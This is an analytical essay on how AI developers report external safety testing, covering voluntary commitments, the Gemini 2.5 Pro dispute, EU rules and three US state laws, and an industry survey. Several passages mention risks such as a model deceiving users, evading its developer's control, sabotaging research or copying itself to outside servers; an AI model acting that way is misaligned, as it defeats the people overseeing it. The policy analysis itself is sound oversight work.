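In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence only in material that the companies had made public by 31 December 2024, not in leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%,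 and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eight companies got the point for external red-teaming, and five got the one for publishing the results of adversarial testing.

| | Published results of adversarial testing | No published results found |
|---|---|---|
| External red-teaming | Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI | Cohere, Google, Meta, Scale AI, Stability AI |
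| No sufficient evidence of external red-teaming | IBM, Microsoft | Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

Only three of the 16 companies got both points, and even those three may not have published what outside testers found, because the second point also covers internal tests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did red-teaming that covered all the risks listed in the first commitment. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with government, because their agreements gave the American institute now called US CAISI direct access to their models.

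The standard for external red-teaming seems uneven. Cohere got the point for taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM didn't, although it had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models, because it didn't say how that company worked. Asking for evidence of a detailed testing programme is reasonable, but then Cohere's single event shouldn't have been enough. Under a stricter standard, fewer than eight companies would have passed.

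A company that scored zero may still have done testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept their promises without publishing the evidence, and they write that only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything. This is a little too generous to the companies, since the first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. IBM did not disclose how its outside testers worked, which may fall short of that promise.

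Small differences between companies' scores probably mean little. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, the average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The scores also describe the end of 2024, and companies have published many system cards since then.

Cumming (2025) announced the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Despite the title, Cumming compares the companies' practices with "emerging global standards" and doesn't identify any specific commitment that a company broke.

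### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google is one of the five companies that received the point for external red-teaming but not the one for results. Its technical report on Gemini mentioned three types of external testing but gave no results from them. A few months after the period Wang and colleagues studied, Google's next major release led to a public dispute about a similar omission.

TIME reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. The fullest timeline is in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, an activist group critical of Google. According to PauseAI, Google published its first safety report on the model almost a month after the public got access, and the report did not mention external testing. On 28 April, Google updated the model card to mention "third party external testers", without identifying them. It published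 further technical reports between April and June, but PauseAI found that none of them named the testers or said whether governments had been involved, which reporters had asked Google directly.

On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the lawmakers accused the company of violating its safety commitments. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they wanted Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to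 publish a specific timeline for its safety evaluations.

PauseAI's background document accuses Google of violating the spirit of Seoul commitment I and explicitly violating commitment VIII. The first charge is weak because commitment I is a promise to assess risks before deployment. A company can assess a model in February, release it in March and publish the assessment in April. The late report is bad for people who started using the model in March, but it isn't evidence that nobody had tested it. The promise about transparency is commitment VII, which has no deadline.

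The charge under commitment VIII is more serious, but PauseAI's version of it depends on Google not mentioning governments. The commitment lists governments as one example of external actors, alongside civil society, academics and the public. A company that fully explained a private testing firm's role would not clearly break the commitment if it did not mention governments.

The better argument for a breach of commitment VIII rests on the word "how". With the phrase "third party external testers", Google disclosed that outsiders took part but explained almost nothing about what they did, and before 28 April the model card did not include even that. If the commitment applies to every model from the day of its release, Google broke it for at least a month. However, the companies did not specify when the explanation was due, or whether they owed one for each model or a single account of their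 usual process. Google could cite either gap in its defence, so on the wording a breach is arguable but not clear-cut.

The White House commitments don't much strengthen the complaint that Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. Google had promised a report on each major model within scope, but hadn't said when it would publish one. It had also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Critics would have a stronger complaint if outsiders did such testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google left out the results.

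Baroness Kidron said it was important to know who had tested the model. This is a reasonable demand, and most of the time a company could easily meet it. But no company had promised to name its testers, either at the White House or in Seoul.

### Expert support for outside testing

Expert opinion is part of the case for asking developers to accept outside testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of large models could take. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

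Between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would help, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. "Audit" here means an outside assessment of the model's safety by someone who can fine-tune the model or has other suitable access, so it is closer to external testing than to a compliance check. A similar share, 63% to 83%, supported having outsiders examine how a company runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, which is a reviewer's job.

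Between 70% and 91% of the experts also supported reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, and for disruption of critical sectors, most of the 27 measures had majority support. People who worry about AI may approve of almost any precaution that sounds sensible, so it is more informative to see which measures they chose over others. When the experts picked the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included third-party audits.

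The sample is a weak point. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, whom they found through publications, recommendations and professional networks, and only a quarter replied. People from industry, who are the most likely to know what an audit would cost or delay, made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of respondents, or about six people. Three of the researchers, including Uuk, were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

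More importantly, the experts were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. None of these assumptions holds for a voluntary promise, so the results support compulsory, supervised testing much more than the testing promised at the White House and in Seoul. Experts also commented that standard evaluation methods are lacking and that auditors need to be independent and competent. The measure they rated did not include publishing the results, so someone could support it and still think the findings should go only to the regulator.

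## What does the law require developers to publish?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how developers of the most powerful AI models report on safety. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public who tested its model. The European rules are the most demanding about the testing itself, but developers send most of what they write about it to a regulator. The American laws require developers to publish a statement about outside testers, but the statement can be very short, and developers don't have to use outside testers at all.

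### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It uses the term "provider" for the company that puts a model on the market, usually the model's developer. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models and carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

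Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, the provider has to describe its evaluation methods and results in detail and, where applicable, its measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Because of the words "and/or", a provider can comply by doing all of this testing itself. If it uses outside testers, it has to describe the arrangements.

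The public has no right to see this documentation. The provider must keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The officials who receive it must keep it confidential.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

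### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes much further than the Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign use the code to show how they meet their duties under the Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, lists four kinds of risk that require particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

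Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory can go without outside evaluators only if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another one, or if it can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

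The exception for comparably safe models is mainly useful for minor releases. Suppose a company had outsiders test a large model in the spring and releases a cheaper version in the autumn. If the cheaper version scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company knows of no other reason it would be more dangerous, a second round of external testing would probably add little. The weakness is that the company runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison itself. A capability benchmark might also miss a change in behavior, such as a greater tendency to deceive users.

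The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is harder to police. A company has to start looking early, for example with a public call, and if it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But evaluators have to meet strict security and confidentiality requirements, and few organisations can do this for a subject like biological weapons. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had searched honestly and found nobody or had set terms so demanding that nobody would accept them.

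Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should receive adequate access to the model, which can include its activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, usually a helpful-only model. The developer should also give them information such as the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and past evaluation results, along with enough computing power and engineering help to rerun tests that break.

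The Code's figure of 20 business days for most evaluations is guidance, so a shorter test does not automatically break the Code. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, would find it hard to justify three days if it relied on Apollo's test alone to satisfy Appendix 3.5 for loss of control. But it had other testers, including UK AISI, and it is unclear from the system card which tests OpenAI counted towards its duties under the Code.

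### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a model report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the subjects the report should document in detail. If independent evaluators took part, the signatory must explain why it chose them and describe the access and resources they had. It must also include or link to any reports they have made available, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If none took part, the signatory must explain which of the two exceptions applied.

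The AI Office should learn from this who tested the model, how the company selected the testers and how much access they had. System cards tend to leave these questions open. A company that used no outside testers has to justify their absence.

The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to mention the external evaluators, even if the report to the AI Office describes them at length.

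This arrangement is reasonable in some ways, because the AI Office can read details that would be dangerous to publish and, unlike most readers, can demand more information when an answer is vague. But customers, researchers and journalists have to trust the office to notice any weak test and act on it. The Code could have required companies to publish names and dates without giving up much safety.

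### What signing the Code changes

Companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until harmonised standards are available, but following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and only companies that follow them get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the Code's legal force when it writes that signatories get this presumption.

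CSET notes that companies that sign the Code can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

A company that declines to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in July 2025, must still give the AI Office the Annex XI documentation, but it hasn't promised to use independent evaluators. A signatory that skipped external evaluation without a valid exception would lose its easiest way of demonstrating compliance, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act itself to fine it.

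### The three American state laws

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force among the three state laws. It is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, takes effect the same day.

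All three use the same thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must include anything about risk assessments or outside evaluators.

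A start-up with $300 million in revenue could therefore release one of the most powerful models in the world without publishing anything about who tested it. The computing threshold is also ten times the EU's, so the European rules for systemic risk would cover a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but none of the three state laws would.

A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to others for use, but doesn't include giving it to somebody mainly to evaluate it. A developer can therefore bring in testers months ahead without publishing anything, but it can't sell access, even to a dozen customers, before publishing the report. This improves on the voluntary commitments, which had no deadline. Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the model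 did. Had SB 53 been in force, that delay would have been illegal if the model was above the computing threshold.

The laws don't require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally. In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

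The range of risks is narrower than in Europe. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Harmful manipulation isn't on the list, so an American report could probably omit tests for it, while a signatory of the European Code may need outsiders to run them.

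### "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"

California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to include in its transparency report "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (section 22757.12(c)(2)(C)). Legislators in New York and Illinois copied that provision's wording exactly.

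Law firms paraphrase this clause differently. ZwillGen reads it as a duty to disclose "whether" outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) refers to their involvement "(if any)". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to involvement "in those assessments", words the legislators didn't include.

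ZwillGen's version is too weak, because a developer that writes only "yes" hasn't described an "extent." Crowell & Moring's addition seems right, since the clause directly follows two items about risk assessments and doesn't otherwise specify what the evaluators were involved in. But it narrows the duty, because an outsider who tested the model only for bias would not have taken part in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

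Suppose an invented company has released a model and had two outside organisations test it. It might try to satisfy the law with this sentence:

> Third-party evaluators tested this model for some of the catastrophic risks described in our framework.

This is probably enough, or close to it. "Some of the catastrophic risks" is a description of extent, although a vague one, and the law requires only a summary. A fuller statement could read:

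> Two outside organisations tested this model before release. Calder Biosecurity had a helpful-only version of the release candidate for 15 working days and tested whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Calder found that the model gave significant help on two of nine tasks, and we added a filter, which Calder has not tested. Northgate Security had the filtered product for four days and tested it for cyber attack. It found no working exploit but considers four days too short to rule one out. Nobody outside the company tested for loss of control. We paid both organisations a fixed fee, and both may publish their own reports.

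The full statement is about a hundred words long and contains nothing that would help someone build a weapon. Someone who read only the short version would not know that a tester found the model gave significant help with biological weapons, that nobody outside the company has checked the fix, or that loss of control was not tested.

The laws don't require developers to name third-party evaluators. They also don't define "third-party evaluator", so it isn't clear whether the term covers a consultant who read the company's results but never used the model. If it does, a developer could describe that consultant's review in words that most readers would take to mean a test.

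**Risk domains.** The law doesn't explicitly require a developer to say which risks outside evaluators helped assess. A developer could write that outsiders took part in "several" assessments, and a reader would not know whether biology was one of them. A court might decide that "extent" includes which assessments the evaluators worked on, and that would be a natural reading.

**Findings.** The law may require more disclosure of external testers' findings than it first appears to. The developer must separately summarise the results of the assessments it conducted under its framework. If the framework makes external testing part of the risk assessment, that summary must cover the testers' results. If the framework treats external testing as an optional extra, the developer has a better case for leaving them out. Even when it must include them, the developer could combine them with its own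 findings, as the White House commitments also allowed.

A developer could comply by writing that no third-party evaluators were involved, because the law requires it to disclose the extent of their involvement, which can be zero. The words "if at all" in the Seoul commitments similarly allow for no involvement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the duty as covering the extent of "any involvement", so there may be none. Publishing that no outside evaluators were involved would be embarrassing, which may encourage some companies to hire a tester.

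### How other parts of the laws strengthen the clause

All three laws prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The invented company could therefore be liable if it wrote that outsiders had tested its model "extensively" when they had only four days with the filtered product. The short statement above is literally true, but a prosecutor could argue that it also misleads readers about the biological risk, because it mentions the evaluators but omits Calder's finding. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

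The developer's own safety framework can matter even more. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach, among other things, "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and safeguards. They don't have to promise to use any third parties, but breaking a promise made in the framework can lead to a penalty. For example, a company that commits to having an independent organisation test every major release for biological risk can't lawfully put out its next major release without that test, while a company that commits to engage outside experts "where appropriate" takes on almost no legal risk.

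This rewards vague drafting. A company can also weaken a specific promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. New York's version is a little tougher because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles these matters. California's law lacks those two words, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical.

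Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These conditions do little for disclosures about testers, because they apply only to information the developer has put in the report. If the law doesn't require a tester's name, the developer can leave it out from the start without explaining why.

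### System cards under SB 53

SB 53 allows a developer to publish the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate transparency report. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which the company published the day it began rolling out the model, is an example of a card that fits this clause.

The card discloses far more about external evaluators than California's SB 53 requires, since it names all five organisations and gives results for each. The law doesn't clearly require the details missing from every passage, such as payment, and it doesn't require OpenAI to say which risk domains had no external test.

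Google's reference to "third party external testers" in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would be a harder case. Those words would be enough under ZwillGen's reading, but a developer that published nothing more today for a model covered by SB 53 should fail a test based on "extent". The Attorney General might not consider such a case worth bringing.

SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to correct a report after publishing it, though OpenAI did so with the Astra card. A developer that knowingly left a serious error in place would still find it hard to claim good faith.

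Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. The damage to the company's reputation from losing a case could well cost it more than the penalty.

Before enforcing SB 53, the Attorney General has to discover that something is wrong. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that without a strong requirement for outside verification, only fairly egregious violations were likely to lead to enforcement. This seems plausible for statements about testers. A missing report is easy to spot, but if a developer overstates what a tester did, perhaps only the two of them will know. SB 53 protects developers' employees who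 work on these risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General, but it doesn't clearly protect an outside tester's staff.

### How New York could require more

California legislators didn't give any agency the power to add items to the transparency report. The state's Department of Technology will make annual recommendations from 2027, but only about definitions such as "frontier model". New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could probably require testers' names, risk domains and access levels without a new law.

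The office, known as DIGIT, has already opened a registration portal for large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. That could give New York's regulators technical staff who can recognise a weak test from its description, which California's regulators seem to lack.

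Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois adds a format and an audit

The maximum penalties in Illinois are the same as in New York. Illinois also requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". If every developer used the same structure, researchers could quickly compare dozens of models. But the law doesn't specify the fields, and a machine-readable summary can still be vague.

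It is somewhat unclear when developers must start publishing transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, gave the date as 1 January 2028. In the enacted text, that date applies to the safety framework and the audit, while the transparency report has no separate date. Reports are therefore probably due from 1 January 2027, when the Act as a whole takes effect. If so, during 2027 developers must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, although the companies affected will generally have one because of California's law.

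The bigger difference is that Illinois requires audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though both considered it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that neither state's final law included one.

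The Illinois General Assembly set fairly strict rules on auditor independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor, but whether it pays and how much may not depend on the results. The auditor must also have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

Under these rules, the developer chooses the auditor and needs an audit every year, so an auditor who delivers an unwelcome report may lose the next contract. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically. It also doesn't expressly bar a company from auditing a developer whose models it tests for a fee, although the auditor would have to disclose any conflicts of interest.

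The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

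The public in Illinois will be entitled to learn far more about the auditors who check a developer's paperwork than about the external testers of its model. The law doesn't expressly require developers to disclose the testers' names, conflicts of interest or methods. Its disclosure rule for auditors already contains most of what a good rule for testers would need, but it doesn't apply to testers.

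### Why the audit need not include a test

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from companies documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. That is accurate if "work" means that the company follows the process. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and statements, and could do the whole job without prompting the model.

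Suppose a developer's framework promises an external biological test before every major release but doesn't specify how much time or access the tester gets. The auditor finds from the contract, the dates and the tester's report that the tester had two days with the filtered product. The developer has kept its promise, so the auditor can truthfully report substantial compliance, even if a helpful-only version of the model would have given excellent instructions for making a pathogen.

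The audit could still make disclosures much more accurate by checking claims that outsiders can't currently verify. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit covers the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor can compare the developer's sentence about "third-party evaluators" with the contracts and the testers' own reports. If the developer had described those two days as extensive testing, a competent auditor should list that as a deviation.

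The developer can redact the auditor's report, so some findings may not reach the public. It can keep those redactions in the copy it shows to state officials on request. A developer that doesn't get an audit faces the same maximum penalties as for other violations of the law.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must report | What they must report about external testing | Who receives it, and when | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
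|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Measures for internal or external adversarial testing, where applicable | AI Office, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | Why they chose the evaluators, what access they gave them and any available reports, or why they used none | AI Office, before release; the public may get a summary that omits the evaluators | None of its own; the Act's fines cover breaches of the Act | Yes, for signatories |
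| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | A summary of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | The public, by the time of deployment | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus anything the regulator adds | The public, by the time of deployment | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, from 1 January 2027 |
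| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but machine-readable; also an annual compliance audit from 2028 | The public, by the time of deployment; the redacted audit report within 30 days of receipt | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, from 1 January 2027 |

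## What does the AI Safety Index survey ask about external testing?

The law doesn't require developers to name their testers publicly, but outsiders can ask the developers directly. The Future of Life Institute grades leading AI developers twice a year and uses a survey to fill gaps in what they have published. The survey, included in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has seven questions about external testing and another about its timing.

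This edition came out in July 2026 and was still the newest on 4 December. Cumming announced the previous winter's edition on 2 December 2025, so the next one may appear soon.

### How the survey works

On 20 April 2026, the Future of Life Institute emailed the survey to nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Five of them answered.

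Most of the questions are multiple choice, with space for explanations. Companies may skip questions that are difficult or inconvenient to answer, so a blank doesn't mean "no". The institute asks companies to leave out confidential information because it publishes all the responses after grading. A company that invented a test would therefore risk a public denial from the supposed tester. If California's SB 53 covers the company, a materially false answer about tests for catastrophic risk might also break the law's ban on misleading statements.

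The institute's staff combine the answers with evidence from system cards, research papers and news reports in "grading sheets", which have a column for each company. On the sheet for external testing, they sort the evidence under headings such as scope, access, independence and timeline. If a company didn't answer the survey, its column contains only what the staff found in public sources. The institute gave the sheets and the survey responses to seven outside reviewers on 3 June. It acknowledges a significant limitation, which is that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume they are true.

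### The questions and their options

| Subject | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer commissioned independent organisations to test the model before release | No; yes, with the name of each organisation and the broad risk domains it covered |
| Each tester's independence | No financial ties; no governance ties; no material commercial dependency; other dependencies, with details |
| Highest level of access any tester had | The filtered product; filters off; a helpful-only or base model; fine-tuning without safety checks; reading and changing the activations or weights |
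| Longest continuous access any tester had | More than five weeks; more than three; more than two; more than one; less than one |
| Publication terms (all that apply) | Testers publish freely after release; testers publish after company review; the model card includes the tester's unredacted report; the company publishes the report after review; the company writes its own summary; the findings stay internal; other |
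| Limits on the number of queries | None; higher than customers' limits; the same; lower |
| Whether the developer logs and keeps testers' interactions with the model | Yes; no; other |
| Whether external tests came before broad internal use | Before; partly; after; other |

The institute left the options for independence blank in the published survey. The options given here are reconstructed from the institute's description of the question and from OpenAI's answer, which refers to the last option.

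### What the answers add to a system card

The question about commissioned tests gives the example answer "UK AISI: cyber-offense, bio-risk", which names the tester and the domains it tested but not the results. The option to answer "no" is also useful, because it asks developers to disclose a lack of external testing. They can leave the subject out of a system card, but in the survey they must either say they have no external testers or leave a conspicuous blank.

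The independence question may add the most information, since none of the six passages on external tests in the GPT-6 Astra card mentions payment or other ties between the testers and the developer.

The survey's options for access closely match the usual range, from the filtered product to the model's weights. However, one option covers both helpful-only models and base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to act as assistants. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so a tester could get much worse results from it than from a helpful-only model. No option covers access to the chain of thought, which OpenAI mentioned in its explanation. A tester who can read a model's activations but not change them doesn't clearly fit any option, because the highest one is for "read/write" access.

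Only one of the six passages in the Astra card gives the length of the test, so even a rough answer about duration would be an improvement. The options overlap if read literally, since a six-week test lasts more than one, two, three and five weeks. The institute clearly wants companies to choose the longest option that applies, and its staff interpreted "more than two weeks" as between two and three. But the ranges are too wide to compare with the European Code of Practice's figure of 20 business days, or four weeks. A company that gave its testers 16 business days and one that gave them 24 would both choose "more than three weeks".

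A question about publication terms helps readers interpret the lack of a published report from a tester. A tester that was free to publish may have had nothing alarming to report, but the lack of a report is very weak evidence of anything if the developer could block publication.

Query limits matter most for rare behaviour, because testers need many runs to detect it. The survey has only one option for limits higher than those customers get, so readers can't tell a small increase from a tenfold one.

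The logging question covers a practice that system cards could easily leave out. A developer that keeps a tester's prompts could train its next model on them, or adjust a filter to block only those requests. The model would then do better if the tester reused the prompts, but it might not be any safer. However, a developer may also need logs to see how a jailbreak worked and fix it. Under the Code of Practice, companies may store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests only with the testers' express permission. The survey has no option for logging with permission, so a "yes" could refer to logging that the Code either allows or forbids.

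The timing question is in the survey's next part, on internal use. Internal deployment is "broad" when many teams use the model for normal work, not just the teams developing or testing it. A model with strong hacking abilities could do damage before any customer has it, for example by sabotaging the company's research or copying itself to outside servers. Since the American state laws don't require public reports on internal use, the survey may be the public's only way to learn whether outsiders tested the model before broad internal use.

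The "partly" option applies if external tests for scheming, cyber attack and situational awareness (roughly, the model's ability to identify what it is and detect when someone is testing it) all came before broad internal use. These domains are sensible to put first because they matter a great deal when a model works on the company's own systems. The question is less clear when testers work in stages. If they test an early checkpoint before staff get the model and test the launch candidate afterwards, a company could reasonably choose "after" or "other".

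The survey also has no question about who chose the test methods, although the Future of Life Institute wants its reviewers to judge this. The institute's definition of good external testing includes four kinds of independence: institutional affiliation, methodological autonomy, access autonomy and publication freedom. The survey covers affiliation and publication, and several questions concern access. But a tester could be unpaid, have the helpful-only model for a month and be free to publish everything, yet still learn little if the developer chose the tasks.

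The survey also doesn't ask what the testers found, what the developer changed afterwards or which checkpoint the testers used. Elsewhere, it asks companies whether they released the same version that they tested in their final safety-framework evaluations. Those evaluations may be entirely internal, so a "yes" doesn't show that outsiders tested the released version.

### Who counts as an independent tester?

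The survey asks companies whether they commissioned "independent (no financial/governance ties to your company)" organisations to test the model. Together, the requirements that testers be commissioned and independent exclude most of the testers that companies use, though each seems reasonable on its own.

Government institutes may not meet the first condition, because developers don't hire them. A company whose only external tester was UK AISI could therefore truthfully answer "no", even though the survey's model answer names UK AISI. A company that answers "no" also skips the questions about access, duration and publication, so readers would learn nothing about the test, even if it was very good.

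Paid testers fail the second condition because payment is a financial tie. Companies usually pay the security firms they commission. If the condition is read strictly, a company whose only tester was a paid firm would also have to answer "no".

This leaves organisations, such as METR, that test a model at the developer's request but don't take its money. Whether even METR qualifies depends on what counts as a financial tie. OpenAI gives all its external assessors free credits for using its models, but lists METR as having no financial ties because it doesn't consider those credits a financial incentive. That seems fair if testers use the credits only for the tests, but a tester that could also use them for its own research would be receiving something of value.

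OpenAI evidently didn't interpret the question strictly. It named SecureBio and Irregular as testers, then left both off its list of testers without financial ties. This was more helpful than a literal answer, but if another company with the same arrangements had followed the wording literally, it might have left both testers out and looked as if it had done less testing.

The institute tried to fix this problem in the 2026 survey with a separate question about financial ties, governance ties and "material commercial dependency". If a single question asks both whether testing took place and whether the tester was independent, a company with a paid tester has to either hide a real test or overstate the tester's independence. The separate question allows the Index to record all external testing and assess independence separately.

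The distinction between a financial tie and commercial dependency is useful. If a developer pays $200,000 each to a consultancy with annual revenue of $400 million and a non-profit with a budget of $1 million, both have a financial tie to the developer. But the fee is 0.05% of the consultancy's revenue and 20% of the non-profit's budget, so the non-profit has far more reason to fear losing the work. The survey doesn't define "material", however, so a company and its testers might disagree in good faith about whether 20% qualifies.

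The revision is incomplete because the published question about commissioned tests still defines independent testers as those without financial or governance ties to the developer. Taken literally, this definition excludes the paid testers the question is meant to cover. The institute could fix the question by asking which outside organisations tested the model before release, whether or not the developer requested or paid for the test.

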